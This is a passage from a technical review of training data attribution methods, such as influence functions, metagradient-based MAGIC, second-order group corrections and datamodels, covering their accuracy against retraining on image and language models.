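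The experiments leave out the extra term, as do the methods under test. They cover multilayer perceptrons on four tabular datasets, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT on the SST-2 sentiment task. For each model, the researchers left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, averaged the reference over 100 random seeds, and compared the scores using cosine similarity, which ignores a common scale factor.

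Grad-Dot was among the best predictors at first but became less accurate with further training. Influence methods that solve for the inverse-Hessian product stayed about as accurate or improved, but never reached Grad-Dot's best similarity. This fits the earlier finding on FashionMNIST that one-step and fully re-optimised rankings can be almost unrelated, since a gradient dot product describes the effect of a short step rather than the long one described by an inverse Hessian. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix also gave consistently better results than using the true Hessian.

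All the similarities were much lower for the image and text models, so comparing against further training instead of retraining doesn't by itself make the approximations good. The ranking of methods also depends on how long the further training lasts, and Wei and colleagues leave the right length as an open question.

Their reported similarities also use a modified reference. Subtracting the run on all the data left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch, so they subtracted the average over the left-out examples instead. This removes any shift common to all removals, so the comparison can't detect a method's errors in predicting that shift.

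### More accurate inverse-Hessian products

Bae and colleagues found that solver error was a small part of the gap. But in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues improved predictions substantially by solving the same equations more accurately.

ASTRA combines EK-FAC with an iterative solver. EK-FAC is quick but biased, and more computation doesn't reduce its bias. A solver such as LiSSA approaches the right answer, but slowly in directions of low curvature. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution, measures how far it is from satisfying the true damped Gauss–Newton equations on a batch of data, and uses the EK-FAC inverse to correct it. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

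Stopping an ordinary solver early has a similar effect to damping. Stopping after J steps with step size α is approximately equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to λ. With a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this adds 0.01, ten times the damping that Bae and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the predictions with the linear datamodeling score, using 100 random halves of the training data. The tasks included regression on tabular data, image classification, and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. They gave EK-FAC and ASTRA the same explicit damping, so differences between the two reflect the quality of the solution. ASTRA scored higher in almost every setting, and around 0.5 in many. Averaging predictions over several trained models often raised the score to about 0.6.

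The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA influence scored 0.6 and EK-FAC influence scored 0.25. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, including that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. Much of EK-FAC's poor score on this network therefore came from an inaccurate derivative.

Wang and colleagues tested which directions mattered by restricting the solution to those above a given curvature and recalculating the scores for networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Keeping only high-curvature directions lowered the score considerably. The solver converged in those directions first, and the score kept rising while the low-curvature directions converged.

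This can explain why Bae and colleagues measured such small solver errors. They compared outputs on the training data, and moving the parameters in a direction of low Gauss–Newton curvature hardly changes those outputs. An error in such a direction would therefore barely affect their comparison, but it can still change the prediction for a test example. They also computed their reference, the linearised PBRF, with a limited number of optimisation steps, so it may have stopped short of convergence in the same directions as the solver.

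The results are evidence against blaming influence functions in general for the failures in the fragility debate, since poor solvers may have caused some of them. But Wang and colleagues tested rankings of half-size training sets, not the removal of single examples.

### Removing one text sequence at a time

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) directly tests single removals on a language model. LoRIF, an influence method for large models, compresses each training gradient with a random projection, stores a simplified version of the result, and applies a damped Gauss–Newton inverse in the compressed space. The simplified version takes less storage, so LoRIF can use a larger projection than LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the compressed gradients in full.

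The test used 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fifty of them were chosen at random for removal before any scores were computed. GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters, was trained for three epochs on the full set and again with each of the 50 sequences left out in turn. Repeating this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs.

Within each seed, the runs shared their initialisation and data order. Leaving out a sequence reduced its batch from eight sequences to seven and left every other batch unchanged. The experiment measured the loss on each of 487 validation sequences. For each validation sequence, the true and predicted effects of each removal were averaged over the seeds, and their rank correlation was then calculated across the 50 removals.

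| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

If the effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the method orders about 64% of pairs of sequences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This is clear evidence that the predictions are related to the effects of retraining from the same starting point, but the correlation is too weak to trust the predicted order of any given pair.

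The intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling only the 487 validation sequences, while the 50 removed sequences and the 50 seeds stay fixed. Every validation sequence shares the same 50 removals, so an unrepresentative choice of removals would shift all the correlations together. Li, Le and colleagues also don't estimate how much leftover noise from the seeds lowers the highest attainable score, so part of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may come from that noise rather than from the methods.

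These correlations are much higher than the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found for cold-start retraining, but the experiments differed in procedure as well as in model. In the LoRIF test, networks trained with and without a given sequence had the same number of epochs, so the effect of longer training cancels out, and averaging over 50 seeds reduces the noise. Each sequence was also about 0.1% of a small training set, which makes its effect easier to detect than in a large corpus.

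LoRIF's advantage over LoGRA probably comes from a better derivative, although they also set their damping by different rules. Both methods still use only the gradients and curvature at the end of training. The test can't separate the error this causes from linearisation error. Separating them would require an exact derivative of the whole training run, such as the one MAGIC computes.

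## Retraining experiments on neural networks with exact derivatives

A training run is a finite sequence of arithmetic operations, so we can differentiate its result with respect to the data weights without an inverse Hessian, even if training never reaches a minimum. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) call the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training the *metagradient*. When that choice is the data weights, the metagradient is exactly the influence function g.

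MAGIC, the attribution method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes this metagradient and uses it for the linear prediction. They test the predictions against models retrained with the same initialisation and data order as the original. Because the derivative is exact and the retrained models differ from the original only in their training data, any disagreement beyond rounding is linearisation error.

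### Differentiating backward through a training run

Let sₜ be everything the optimiser carries into step t. For plain gradient descent this is just the parameters, while the Adam optimiser also keeps two running averages of past gradients. One training step is

sₜ₊₁ = uₜ(sₜ, w)

where the update uₜ uses the gradients of the examples in batch Bₜ, each multiplied by its data weight. An example's weight affects the final model through every batch that contains the example, and each of these effects passes through all the later steps. The chain rule collects them in a single backward pass. Let dₜ be the derivative of the measurement with respect to sₜ, with the rest of training carried out as usual.

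1. Start from the trained model, with d_T = ∇φ(s_T).
2. For each step from the last to the first, load sₜ and its batch, and compute the step's contribution βₜ = (∂uₜ/∂w)ᵀdₜ₊₁.
3. Move the derivative back one step with dₜ = (∂uₜ/∂sₜ)ᵀdₜ₊₁.
4. Add up all the βₜ to get g.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, this becomes

dₜ = (I − ηHₜ)dₜ₊₁

gᵢ = −η Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)ᵀdₜ₊₁

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's summed loss at θₜ, and the sum runs over the steps whose batch contains example i. Each appearance of the example adds a dot product between its gradient at that moment and the test gradient, after the curvature of the later steps has reshaped the test gradient. Grad-Dot keeps only one such product, computed at the final parameters.

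The backward pass uses the states in reverse order, which causes a memory problem. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate value of the computation, as Gunn notes, and here the computation is an entire training run. Differentiating one step at a time means storing only the states, but these still take a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues train a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters for 2,000 steps using momentum, so each state has about 20 million numbers. At four bytes per number, storing every state would take about 160 gigabytes.

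Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the rest. Suppose training has 1,000 steps. The first run saves every hundredth state. To go backward through the last hundred steps, REPLAY reruns them from state 900 and saves every tenth state, then reruns the last ten from state 990 and saves all of them. Once it has differentiated those ten steps, it discards their states and does the same for the ten before. It holds at most about 30 states in memory at once and does about as much computation as four training runs. In general, for T training steps, splitting each stretch into k parts requires storing about k·log_k(T) states and doing the computation of 1 + log_k(T) training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom say that in practice REPLAY takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

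### Two steps by hand

Take a model with a single parameter θ, and two training examples, A with value 2 and B with value 6. The loss on each is ½(θ − x)². Start at θ = 0 and take two gradient steps on both examples with a learning rate of 0.25:

- The gradients at 0 are −2 and −6, so θ moves up by 0.25 × 8, to 2.
- The gradients at 2 are 0 and −4, so θ moves up by 0.25 × 4, to 3.

Training therefore stops at 3, short of the minimum at 4. The measurement is the final value of θ, so the derivative at the end is 1. The summed loss has curvature 2, so going back one step multiplies the derivative by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

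B's second appearance contributes −0.25 × (−4) × 1 = 1, and its first contributes −0.25 × (−6) × 0.5 = 0.75, so g_B = 1.75. The same calculation gives g_A = 0.25.

| Removed | True change | Metagradient prediction | Inverse-Hessian formula at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.375 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| B | −2.125 | −1.75 | −1.5 |

The inverse-Hessian formula has the wrong sign for A. If training ran to the minimum, removing the smaller number would raise θ from 4 to 6. After only two steps, though, removing it mainly reduces the upward push on θ, so θ ends lower. The metagradient accounts for this because it differentiates the two steps that training took.

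The metagradient prediction is also inexact because it is linear in B's weight w, while the final parameter is 0.875 + 2.5w − 0.375w². The squared term appears because B's weight changes where the first step ends, which changes B's gradient at the second step.

### Metasmoothness

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same as a training example's weight goes from full to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call a learning algorithm smooth if small changes to the data weights cause only small changes in this derivative, whatever the measurement.

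Engstrom and colleagues call this property *metasmoothness* and estimate it by finite differences. They train the model three times, with data weights w, w + δv and w + 2δv, where v is a direction and δ is a step size. They then compare the slope of one measurement over the first interval with its slope over the second. The smaller the difference relative to δ, the smoother the training. A second version uses the model's parameters instead of one measurement. Each parameter is scored by whether it moves in the same direction over both intervals, and the scores are averaged, with more weight on parameters that moved further. The result runs from −1, when every parameter reverses direction, to 1, when none does.

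The linear prediction can be badly wrong when the output isn't a smooth function of the data weights. Suppose that f(w) = w + 0.01·sin(1000w) for a single data weight w. Removing the example moves w from 1 to 0 and changes the output by about −1, because the sine term is tiny. But the slope at w = 1 is about 6.6, so the linear prediction is −6.6. A line of slope 1 would predict the change well, but differentiating at w = 1 doesn't give that slope. If the ripples are as large as the effects of removal, no linear prediction is accurate, because the output changes unpredictably as examples are removed. Every method that adds up per-example scores then fails, however it computes them. Ilyas and Engstrom restrict MAGIC to smooth training for this reason.

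Several changes make training smoother:

- In image classifiers, Engstrom and colleagues place batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's values across the batch, before the activation function.
- They use average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a small change can abruptly switch which one it uses.
- They scale down the network's outputs and make its layers wider.
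- For Adam, they add a constant, ε_root, inside the square root that the update divides by. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, and adding 10⁻⁸ caps it at 5,000.

Smoother training can reduce accuracy. In an extreme case, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026, *MathaMAGICal*) trained an 86-million-parameter language model on text and arithmetic. The model solved 189 of 200 held-out problems with their reference settings, but none when they damped the optimiser more strongly.

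Ilyas and Engstrom also offer a workaround, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the initialisation. They found this was enough to make the remaining training smooth. The metagradient then does not account for anything the model learned during those first steps, so it no longer predicts what would have happened if an example had been missing from the start.

### MAGIC against retraining

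Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings:

- They trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs, and predicted the loss on 50 test images.
- They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on 4,608 chunks of Wikipedia text for four epochs, and predicted the loss on 50 test chunks.
- They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on about 270,000 instruction-following examples, and predicted the loss on 32 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

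To test MAGIC, researchers removed random fractions of the training data in each setting, retrained the model, and computed the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation. With 1% removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The baselines, TRAK and an EK-FAC influence function, reached only about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. On GPT-2, MAGIC's score was also close to 1.

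Some of this gap comes from the choice of test. TRAK and EK-FAC approximate the average behaviour of a training procedure, but here all the retrained models shared one seed. The comparison also didn't include more accurate solvers such as ASTRA. Still, MAGIC's predictions were close to the true losses in absolute terms.

The correlation fell in all three settings as they removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute the decline to curvature.

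They also describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors. This holds close to the full-data point, where no other line is more accurate than the tangent, but a different line can do better for larger removals. In the two-step example, the tangent has a slope of 1.75 in B's weight, but a line of slope 2.125 predicts the effect of removing B exactly.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

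Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with more queries and more retrained models. They used 500 queries per task and 300 retrained models at each removal fraction, and averaged over ten seeds for a ResNet-9 and four runs for a GPT-2-style language model. The language model was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and each of its queries was the loss on the token after a held-out chunk of text. For this model, they applied attribution only to fine-tuning, which started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint.

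| | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random initialisation | Pretrained checkpoint |
| Parameters | 10 million | 92 million |
| Training examples | 50,000 | 2,048 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 256 |
| Passes over the data | 20 | 2 |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW |
| Score with 1% removed | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| Score with 5% removed | 0.778 | 0.996 |

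The ResNet-9's output is noticeably nonlinear in the data weights, whereas the language model's output is almost linear even when 5% of the data is removed. If we treat the scores as ordinary correlations and square them, the linear prediction leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained for ResNet-9 at 1% removal and 40% at 5%. For the language model, it leaves about 1% unexplained in both cases.

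The small learning rate could explain much of this. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned with a peak rate of 0.000005, less than a hundredth of the rate they used in pretraining. If fine-tuning barely changes the model, then an example's gradient is nearly the same whether or not the other examples are present, so their effects add up. Likewise, in the two-step example, the prediction for removing B falls 18% short of the true change at a learning rate of 0.25, but only 1.3% short at 0.025.

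However, the two settings also differ in data, architecture, optimiser and length of training, and Chen and colleagues say that they are not directly comparable. No experiment in the paper trains the language model from scratch or fine-tunes the image classifier, so we can't tell whether the starting point matters in itself, or only because fine-tuning tends to be short and gentle. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a linear response either. The GPT-2 that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned became harder to predict as more data was removed, with a peak learning rate 160 times higher than Chen and colleagues'.

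It is also unclear why the ResNet-9 score at 1% is 0.909 here and 0.96 in the earlier paper. Both groups trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, but Ilyas and Engstrom's run was shorter (600 steps) and used larger batches and a different kind of pooling. Any of these differences could change how smooth the training is. The earlier average also covers only 50 test images.

### Long runs and short windows

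Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to language models in the middle of pretraining, which helps separate the effect of training length from that of the starting point. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic, and measured the loss on held-out arithmetic problems.

They first tried to differentiate a full run of 30,518 steps at the smaller size. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each backward step. Even 0.4% growth per step multiplies the derivative by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, while the largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

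Capping the derivative's size during the backward pass made all the attribution scores finite but not useful. The linear datamodeling scores for two seeds were 0.22 and 0.17, with only 12 retrained subsets each, and neither was distinguishable from chance. This isn't a fair test of the exact linear prediction, since a capped derivative is no longer exact. But an uncapped derivative would hardly have helped. When the derivative is that large, a tiny change in an early example's weight has an enormous effect on the loss, and the loss can't keep changing at that rate all the way to a weight of zero.

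Short stretches of the same kind of training gave very different results. Lee and colleagues trained a saved checkpoint for 100 more steps on new data and attributed only those steps. At the larger size, they did this at four stages of learning, from before the model could solve any held-out problem to when it could solve most of them. The median score across queries was 0.86 at the stage when the model had just started to solve problems, and at least 0.99 at the other three. The curvature may be greater while a skill is emerging, but the evidence for this is a single window from a single run.

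A short run from a partly trained checkpoint can be nearly as predictable as gentle fine-tuning, so the linear prediction doesn't require a finished pretrained model. The length of the run seems to matter, because a window of 400 steps scored −0.08 at the smaller size. But Lee and colleagues changed the batch size along with the number of steps, so they can't separate the two effects. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same retrained models, so not every simple score works on short windows.

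### What removing 500 images implies about removing one

One per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 500 images. Neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen and colleagues report removing training examples one at a time, so their results support the accuracy of leave-one-out predictions only indirectly.

The implication has some support. Chen and colleagues prove that if we sum two lists of per-example scores over random subsets of a fixed size, the ordinary correlation between the sums equals the correlation between the lists. A score of 0.96 therefore means that the metagradient correlates strongly with whichever list of per-image effects best describes the retrained models. But each of those effects comes from removing an image together with 499 others. The prediction for removing one image alone should be better if f is smooth, because the step is much smaller, but it could be worse if f has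 fine ripples, because they would be large compared with the effect of one image.

Chen and colleagues' two ResNet-9 scores don't fit a smooth response perfectly. If the errors come from interactions between pairs of removed images, the ratio of missed to predicted variance should grow at least fivefold between 1% and 5% removal, because the variance of the linear part grows in proportion to the number of images removed and the variance of the pair effects grows with the square of that number. The ratio actually grows about threefold, from 0.21 to 0.65. Part of the error at 1% may come from fine ripples or rounding, which wouldn't fade with smaller removals. Alternatively, higher-order effects may reduce the error at 5%, in which case single removals could still be very predictable. Retraining without individual images would settle this, and 300 such runs would take no more computation than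 the 300 models Chen and colleagues trained for each removal fraction.

The language-model results are closer to single removals, since 1% there is about 20 chunks of text. They show no decline between 20 and 100 chunks, so a sudden failure at one chunk is unlikely.

### One replay per query

REPLAY starts from the gradient of one measurement, so each test query needs its own backward pass through training. For a single CIFAR-10 query, this takes about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower. But those methods share most of their computation across queries, while MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries. At 15 minutes each, 500 queries would take more than five days.

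With enough queries, retraining can take a similar amount of compute to calculating exact influence. Chen and colleagues computed exact influence for up to 600 queries on their language model. If each query's replay takes as much compute as three to five training runs, as in MAGIC's experiments, 600 queries would take the equivalent of 1,800 to 3,000 runs. Retraining once without each of the 2,048 fine-tuning examples would take 2,048 runs and give the exact leave-one-out effects for any number of queries.

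Chen and colleagues reduce the cost by sharing replays between queries. Differentiation is linear, so one replay on a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the queries' influence scores. With fewer replays than queries, they estimate the individual scores as follows:

1. Choose a weighted combination of the queries and run one replay on it. The result is a list with one number per training example.
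2. Calculate how the final parameters would respond if the data weights changed in proportion to that list. This takes one forward-mode pass, which follows the derivative through training from start to finish and needs little extra memory.
3. Take the dot product of this response with each query's gradient. This gives the overlap between the query's unknown scores and the measured list.
4. After several rounds, estimate each query's scores as the combination of measured lists that comes closest to them.

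The two methods differ in how they choose the combinations. MAGE uses directions that many large query gradients share, which minimises the total error over all the scores. SPELL adjusts for the size of each query's scores so that every query counts about equally, as it does in the linear datamodeling score. The adjustment matters because, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the sizes span more than eight orders of magnitude, and the top quarter of queries accounts for 99% of the sum of squared scores. With 500 replays, MAGE's relative error over the whole set was under 0.5%, but its average error per query was 45%.

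Sharing loses a lot of accuracy. The table gives linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Replays | MAGE, ResNet-9 | SPELL, ResNet-9 | MAGE, language model | SPELL, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 500, one per query | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL keeps less than 40% of the full score, and with a fifth it keeps about half. This loss comes from a worse estimate of the derivative, since f is no more curved than before. A better choice of combinations would probably recover little of it. Chen and colleagues computed a near-ideal choice, which requires knowing all the exact scores in advance, and with 50 replays it reached only 0.39 on ResNet-9 and 0.46 on the language model. Different queries depend on the training data in ways too varied for a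 few dozen shared lists to capture.

When compute is limited, it is possible to check in advance which queries will be predicted poorly. The size of a query's influence scores closely follows the size of its gradient, with a rank correlation above 0.99 in both settings, and the gradient is available as soon as training ends. When a few queries have much larger gradients than the rest, MAGE predicts those few very well and the others poorly. On CIFAR-10, with 500 replays for 1,000 queries, MAGE scored 0.92 on the quarter of queries with the largest influence scores and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, while SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. The exact metagradient scored 0.88 even on the quarter with the smallest influence scores, so these queries can be predicted well with one replay each.

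## Removing many examples at once

Many attribution questions concern a group of examples, such as everything from one website, all the labels from one annotator, or every copy of a repeated document. The linear prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores, so it ignores interactions between members. Linear regression has an exact formula for the effect of removing a group, which shows what the sum leaves out.

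### A group in linear regression

Let S be the group, X_S the rows of X that belong to it, and r_S its residuals under the full model. Let r′_S be the residuals on the same examples under θ₋S, the model retrained without them. The retrained model has zero gradient on the remaining data, which rearranges to

θ₋S − θ̂ = −(XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀr′_S

The linear prediction has the same form but uses the old residuals r_S. The residuals change because the parameters move, so r′_S = r_S − X_S(θ₋S − θ̂). Substituting the first formula into this one gives r′_S = r_S + Lr′_S, where L = X_S(XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ. Solving for r′_S yields the exact change:

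θ₋S − θ̂ = −(XᵀX)⁻¹X_Sᵀ(I − L)⁻¹r_S

The diagonal of L holds the leverages of the removed examples, and the other entries are *cross-leverages*. The entry for examples i and j is how much the fitted value for i rises when the label of j rises by one unit.

The linear prediction replaces (I − L)⁻¹ with the identity matrix, so it ignores both the leverages on the diagonal of L and the cross-leverages off the diagonal. For linear regression, rescaled influence functions sum the exact effects of single removals, which keeps the diagonal of L but sets the cross-leverages to zero.

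Suppose the data contain at least three identical points, each with leverage 0.3. Their cross-leverages are then also 0.3, and removing k of them has k/(1 − 0.3k) times the linearly predicted effect of removing one. The table uses that predicted effect as its unit.

| Copies removed | Linear prediction | Sum of exact single removals | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.86 | 5 |
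| 3 | 3 | 4.29 | 30 |

As long as one copy of a duplicated example remains, the fit stays near its old position. Removing a single copy therefore has little effect, and most of the change comes when the last copy is removed.

Summing the exact effects of single removals can also overshoot, and can be less accurate than the linear prediction. If two points each have leverage 0.3, with a cross-leverage of −0.2 and equal residuals, the true change from removing both is 1.11 times the linear prediction, while the summed effects are 1.43 times the linear prediction.

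### The second-order term

For other models, the second-order term of the Taylor series gives the leading correction. Let u = H⁻¹Σ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), summed over the group, be the predicted change in the parameters. Differentiating the stationarity condition twice gives, for full removal,

f(without S) − f(**1**) ≈ ∇φᵀu + ½uᵀ(∇²φ)u + ∇φᵀH⁻¹(H_S u − ½T[u,u])

where H_S is the Hessian of the removed examples' losses and T[u,u] is the third derivative of the summed training loss, applied twice to u.

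- ∇φᵀu is the linear prediction.
- ½uᵀ(∇²φ)u is the curvature of the measurement. It is zero if the measurement is linear in the parameters.
- The last term is the curvature of the parameter response. The part with H_S accounts for the curvature that the removed examples take with them, and the part with T accounts for how the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move.

For the two identical points and a measurement linear in the parameters, the H_S part adds 1.2 to the linear prediction of 2, giving 3.2, which is still well short of 5.

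Correcting only one of the two curvatures can make the prediction more or less accurate. Removing the 10 in the earlier example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with squared error against a test value of 3 as the measurement, shows both effects.

| Terms included | Change in squared error |
|---|---|
| Linear only | −2.40 |
| Linear and parameter response | −2.88 |
| Linear and measurement curvature | −0.96 |
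| All terms up to second order | −1.44 |
| True change | −0.75 |

The parameter correction moves the mean further along a tangent that is already too steep, so on its own it makes the prediction worse. The full second-order estimate is also worse than the estimate that includes only measurement curvature, because it omits the third-order term of +0.48.

Both second-order parts are sums over pairs of removed examples, including each example paired with itself. A group of k examples has k² such pairs but only k first-order terms, so the relative error grows roughly in proportion to k if the examples all push the model in the same direction.

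### Removing up to a quarter of the data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the summed scores on five datasets, using logistic regression with an L2 penalty. They tried to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. For each dataset they built usually 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value, came from one cluster, or belonged to one class. Others contained examples with large positive or large negative influence on a particular test example. A few were random, for comparison.

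Retraining the model without each group showed the actual change in a test prediction, in the loss on that test example, and in the loss on the removed examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, even where the errors in size were large. The predicted effects usually had the right sign but were too small.

The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. The example of the mean suggests that this is because the loss curves upward. A linear approximation therefore overstates how far the loss can fall, which counteracts the underestimate of the parameter change. Koh and colleagues found that computing the exact test loss at the predicted parameters reduced the error.

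The high correlations may not hold for groups of similar size and type. The groups tested differ a hundredfold in size, and many came from opposite ends of the influence ranking, so their true effects are spread widely and are easier to order.

To find the source of the error, Koh and colleagues also computed a full Newton step for each group. On most of the datasets where they ran it, the Newton step came very close to retraining. The error in the summed scores therefore came mainly from ignoring how removing the group changes the curvature, as in linear regression.

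They also proved that the correlation is not guaranteed. When a group consists of k copies of one example, the Newton estimate for a test prediction is the linear prediction divided by one minus k times a leverage-like number, as in the table above. If this factor varies widely between groups, the linear predictions can rank the groups in the wrong order. They built a small dataset on two axes where this happens.

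With groups of different examples, the linear prediction can also have the wrong sign. A second constructed dataset had 120 points in 60 dimensions, from which pairs were selected whose linear and Newton parameter changes differed most in direction. A test input was then chosen to make the two estimates nearly uncorrelated, and for some pairs they had opposite signs. Because both the pairs and the input were chosen to cause failure, the example shows that failure is possible but not how common it is.

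Predictions for groups that arise naturally in a dataset were mixed but mostly good. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, the labels came from 28 rules that a parser had derived from people's written explanations. The predicted and actual effects of removing each rule's examples had a rank correlation of 1. For the MultiNLI language dataset, Koh and colleagues removed each of 380 crowdworkers' contributions in turn and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test text.

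### Adding back one curvature or the other

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) add a second-order term to the approximation of how the parameters change when examples are removed. They keep the part of this term that contains H_S, drop the part that contains the third derivative on the assumption that it is small, and still use a linear approximation for the measurement. They also rescale the weights of the remaining examples to keep the total weight the same, which multiplies the first-order term by 1/(1 − q) when a share q of the data is removed. When the fitted parameter is an average, this rescaling alone corrects the prediction for removing a random half of the data, which would otherwise be half the true change.

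The main tests used logistic regression on a synthetic dataset and on MNIST, removing groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data. They measured the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining. With half of MNIST removed, the correlation was over 55% higher than for first-order scores. The gain was slight for small random groups but at least 15% for single-class groups of every size. This fits the algebra, since examples of one class share directions in parameter space and have large cross-leverages.

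The second-order correction did little for a network with two hidden layers that Basu and colleagues trained on MNIST. Neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the results of retraining, and both were too small. Adding terms to a Taylor series can't correct for a wrong derivative or for a retrained network that ends near a different minimum.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a term for the curvature of the measurement, ½uᵀ(∇²φ)u, and leaves the parameter response linear. This term splits into one number for each pair of examples. For two-class logistic regression, the number is the product of the two examples' prediction errors and a measure of how similar their inputs are. When the inputs are similar, it is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ.

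One experiment used six combinations of model and dataset, from logistic regression on MNIST to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination, 50 groups of training examples were removed one group at a time, and the model was retrained from scratch each time to measure the change in average test loss. Each group, usually of 400 examples, consisted of a randomly chosen example and those for which the model gave the most similar outputs.

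The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six settings, up to 0.67 higher than the first-order score's. Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable on the same tasks, and adding it to the new estimate either made almost no difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

The choice of measurement probably explains part of this gain. Training lowers the average loss on the training data, so the average test loss is often close to a minimum too, and its gradient is small. This makes the linear term small, so the quadratic term can dominate. It isn't clear how much of the gain would remain with a measurement closer to linear.

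The pairwise term that Heo and colleagues present as a measure of redundancy between examples captures only the redundancy that arises from curvature in the measurement φ. In the example of two identical points, if the measurement is a prediction from the linear model, ∇²φ is zero, so their correction is also zero and the estimate stays at 2, while the true change is 5. The redundancy in this example lies entirely in the parameter response, which Basu and colleagues correct.

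### Fitting a line to retrained models

Influence functions take the tangent to f at the full-data point. Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead fit a line to the outcomes of models trained on many different subsets. Fitting the line requires many training runs but no derivative, and the line can describe f far from the full-data point.

If each example is included in a subset independently and with the same probability, the coefficient for example i in the best linear fit is the average outcome with i minus the average outcome without it, taken over random choices of the other examples. A leave-one-out effect is the same difference with all the other examples present.

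For the model that needs group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4, all leave-one-out effects from the full set are zero, but the coefficients over random subsets are not. When each group is included with probability one half, adding group 1 raises the chance that the subset contains group 1 or 2 from 0.5 to 1. The subset also contains group 3 or 4 three quarters of the time, so the coefficient for group 1 is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The other three groups have the same coefficient by symmetry.

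The fitted line reflects that every group matters, but it makes large errors. With only groups 1 and 2 missing, it predicts a success rate of 0.56 when the true rate is zero. With all four groups present, it predicts 1.31.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a Fourier expansion to describe the best-fitting line. The expansion writes the outcome as a constant plus terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on. These terms are uncorrelated over random subsets, so the variance of the outcome is the sum of their variances. The best line consists of the constant and the single-example terms, and its squared error is the combined variance of the remaining terms. In the four-group example, the single-group terms account for 57% of the variance, which is the most any line can explain. Adding the pair terms would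 raise the share to 92%.

Saunshi and colleagues also show how to estimate the error of the best linear fit without computing that fit, using *noise stability*. They draw a random subset, then a second in which each example keeps its status (in or out) with probability ρ and otherwise has it redrawn. A term involving d examples contributes its variance times ρᵈ to the covariance between the two outcomes, so measuring the covariance at several values of ρ separates the single-example terms from the rest. This tests whether additive scores of any kind can work for a given measurement, at least on random subsets.

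If they can't, one can fit something more flexible than a line. A polynomial datamodel adds a coefficient for each pair or triple of training groups. A kernel datamodel, such as the one in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026), can also represent nonlinear effects. The tensor-network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues can represent interactions among many groups without a separate coefficient for each combination. One version adds up R products, each with one factor per group:

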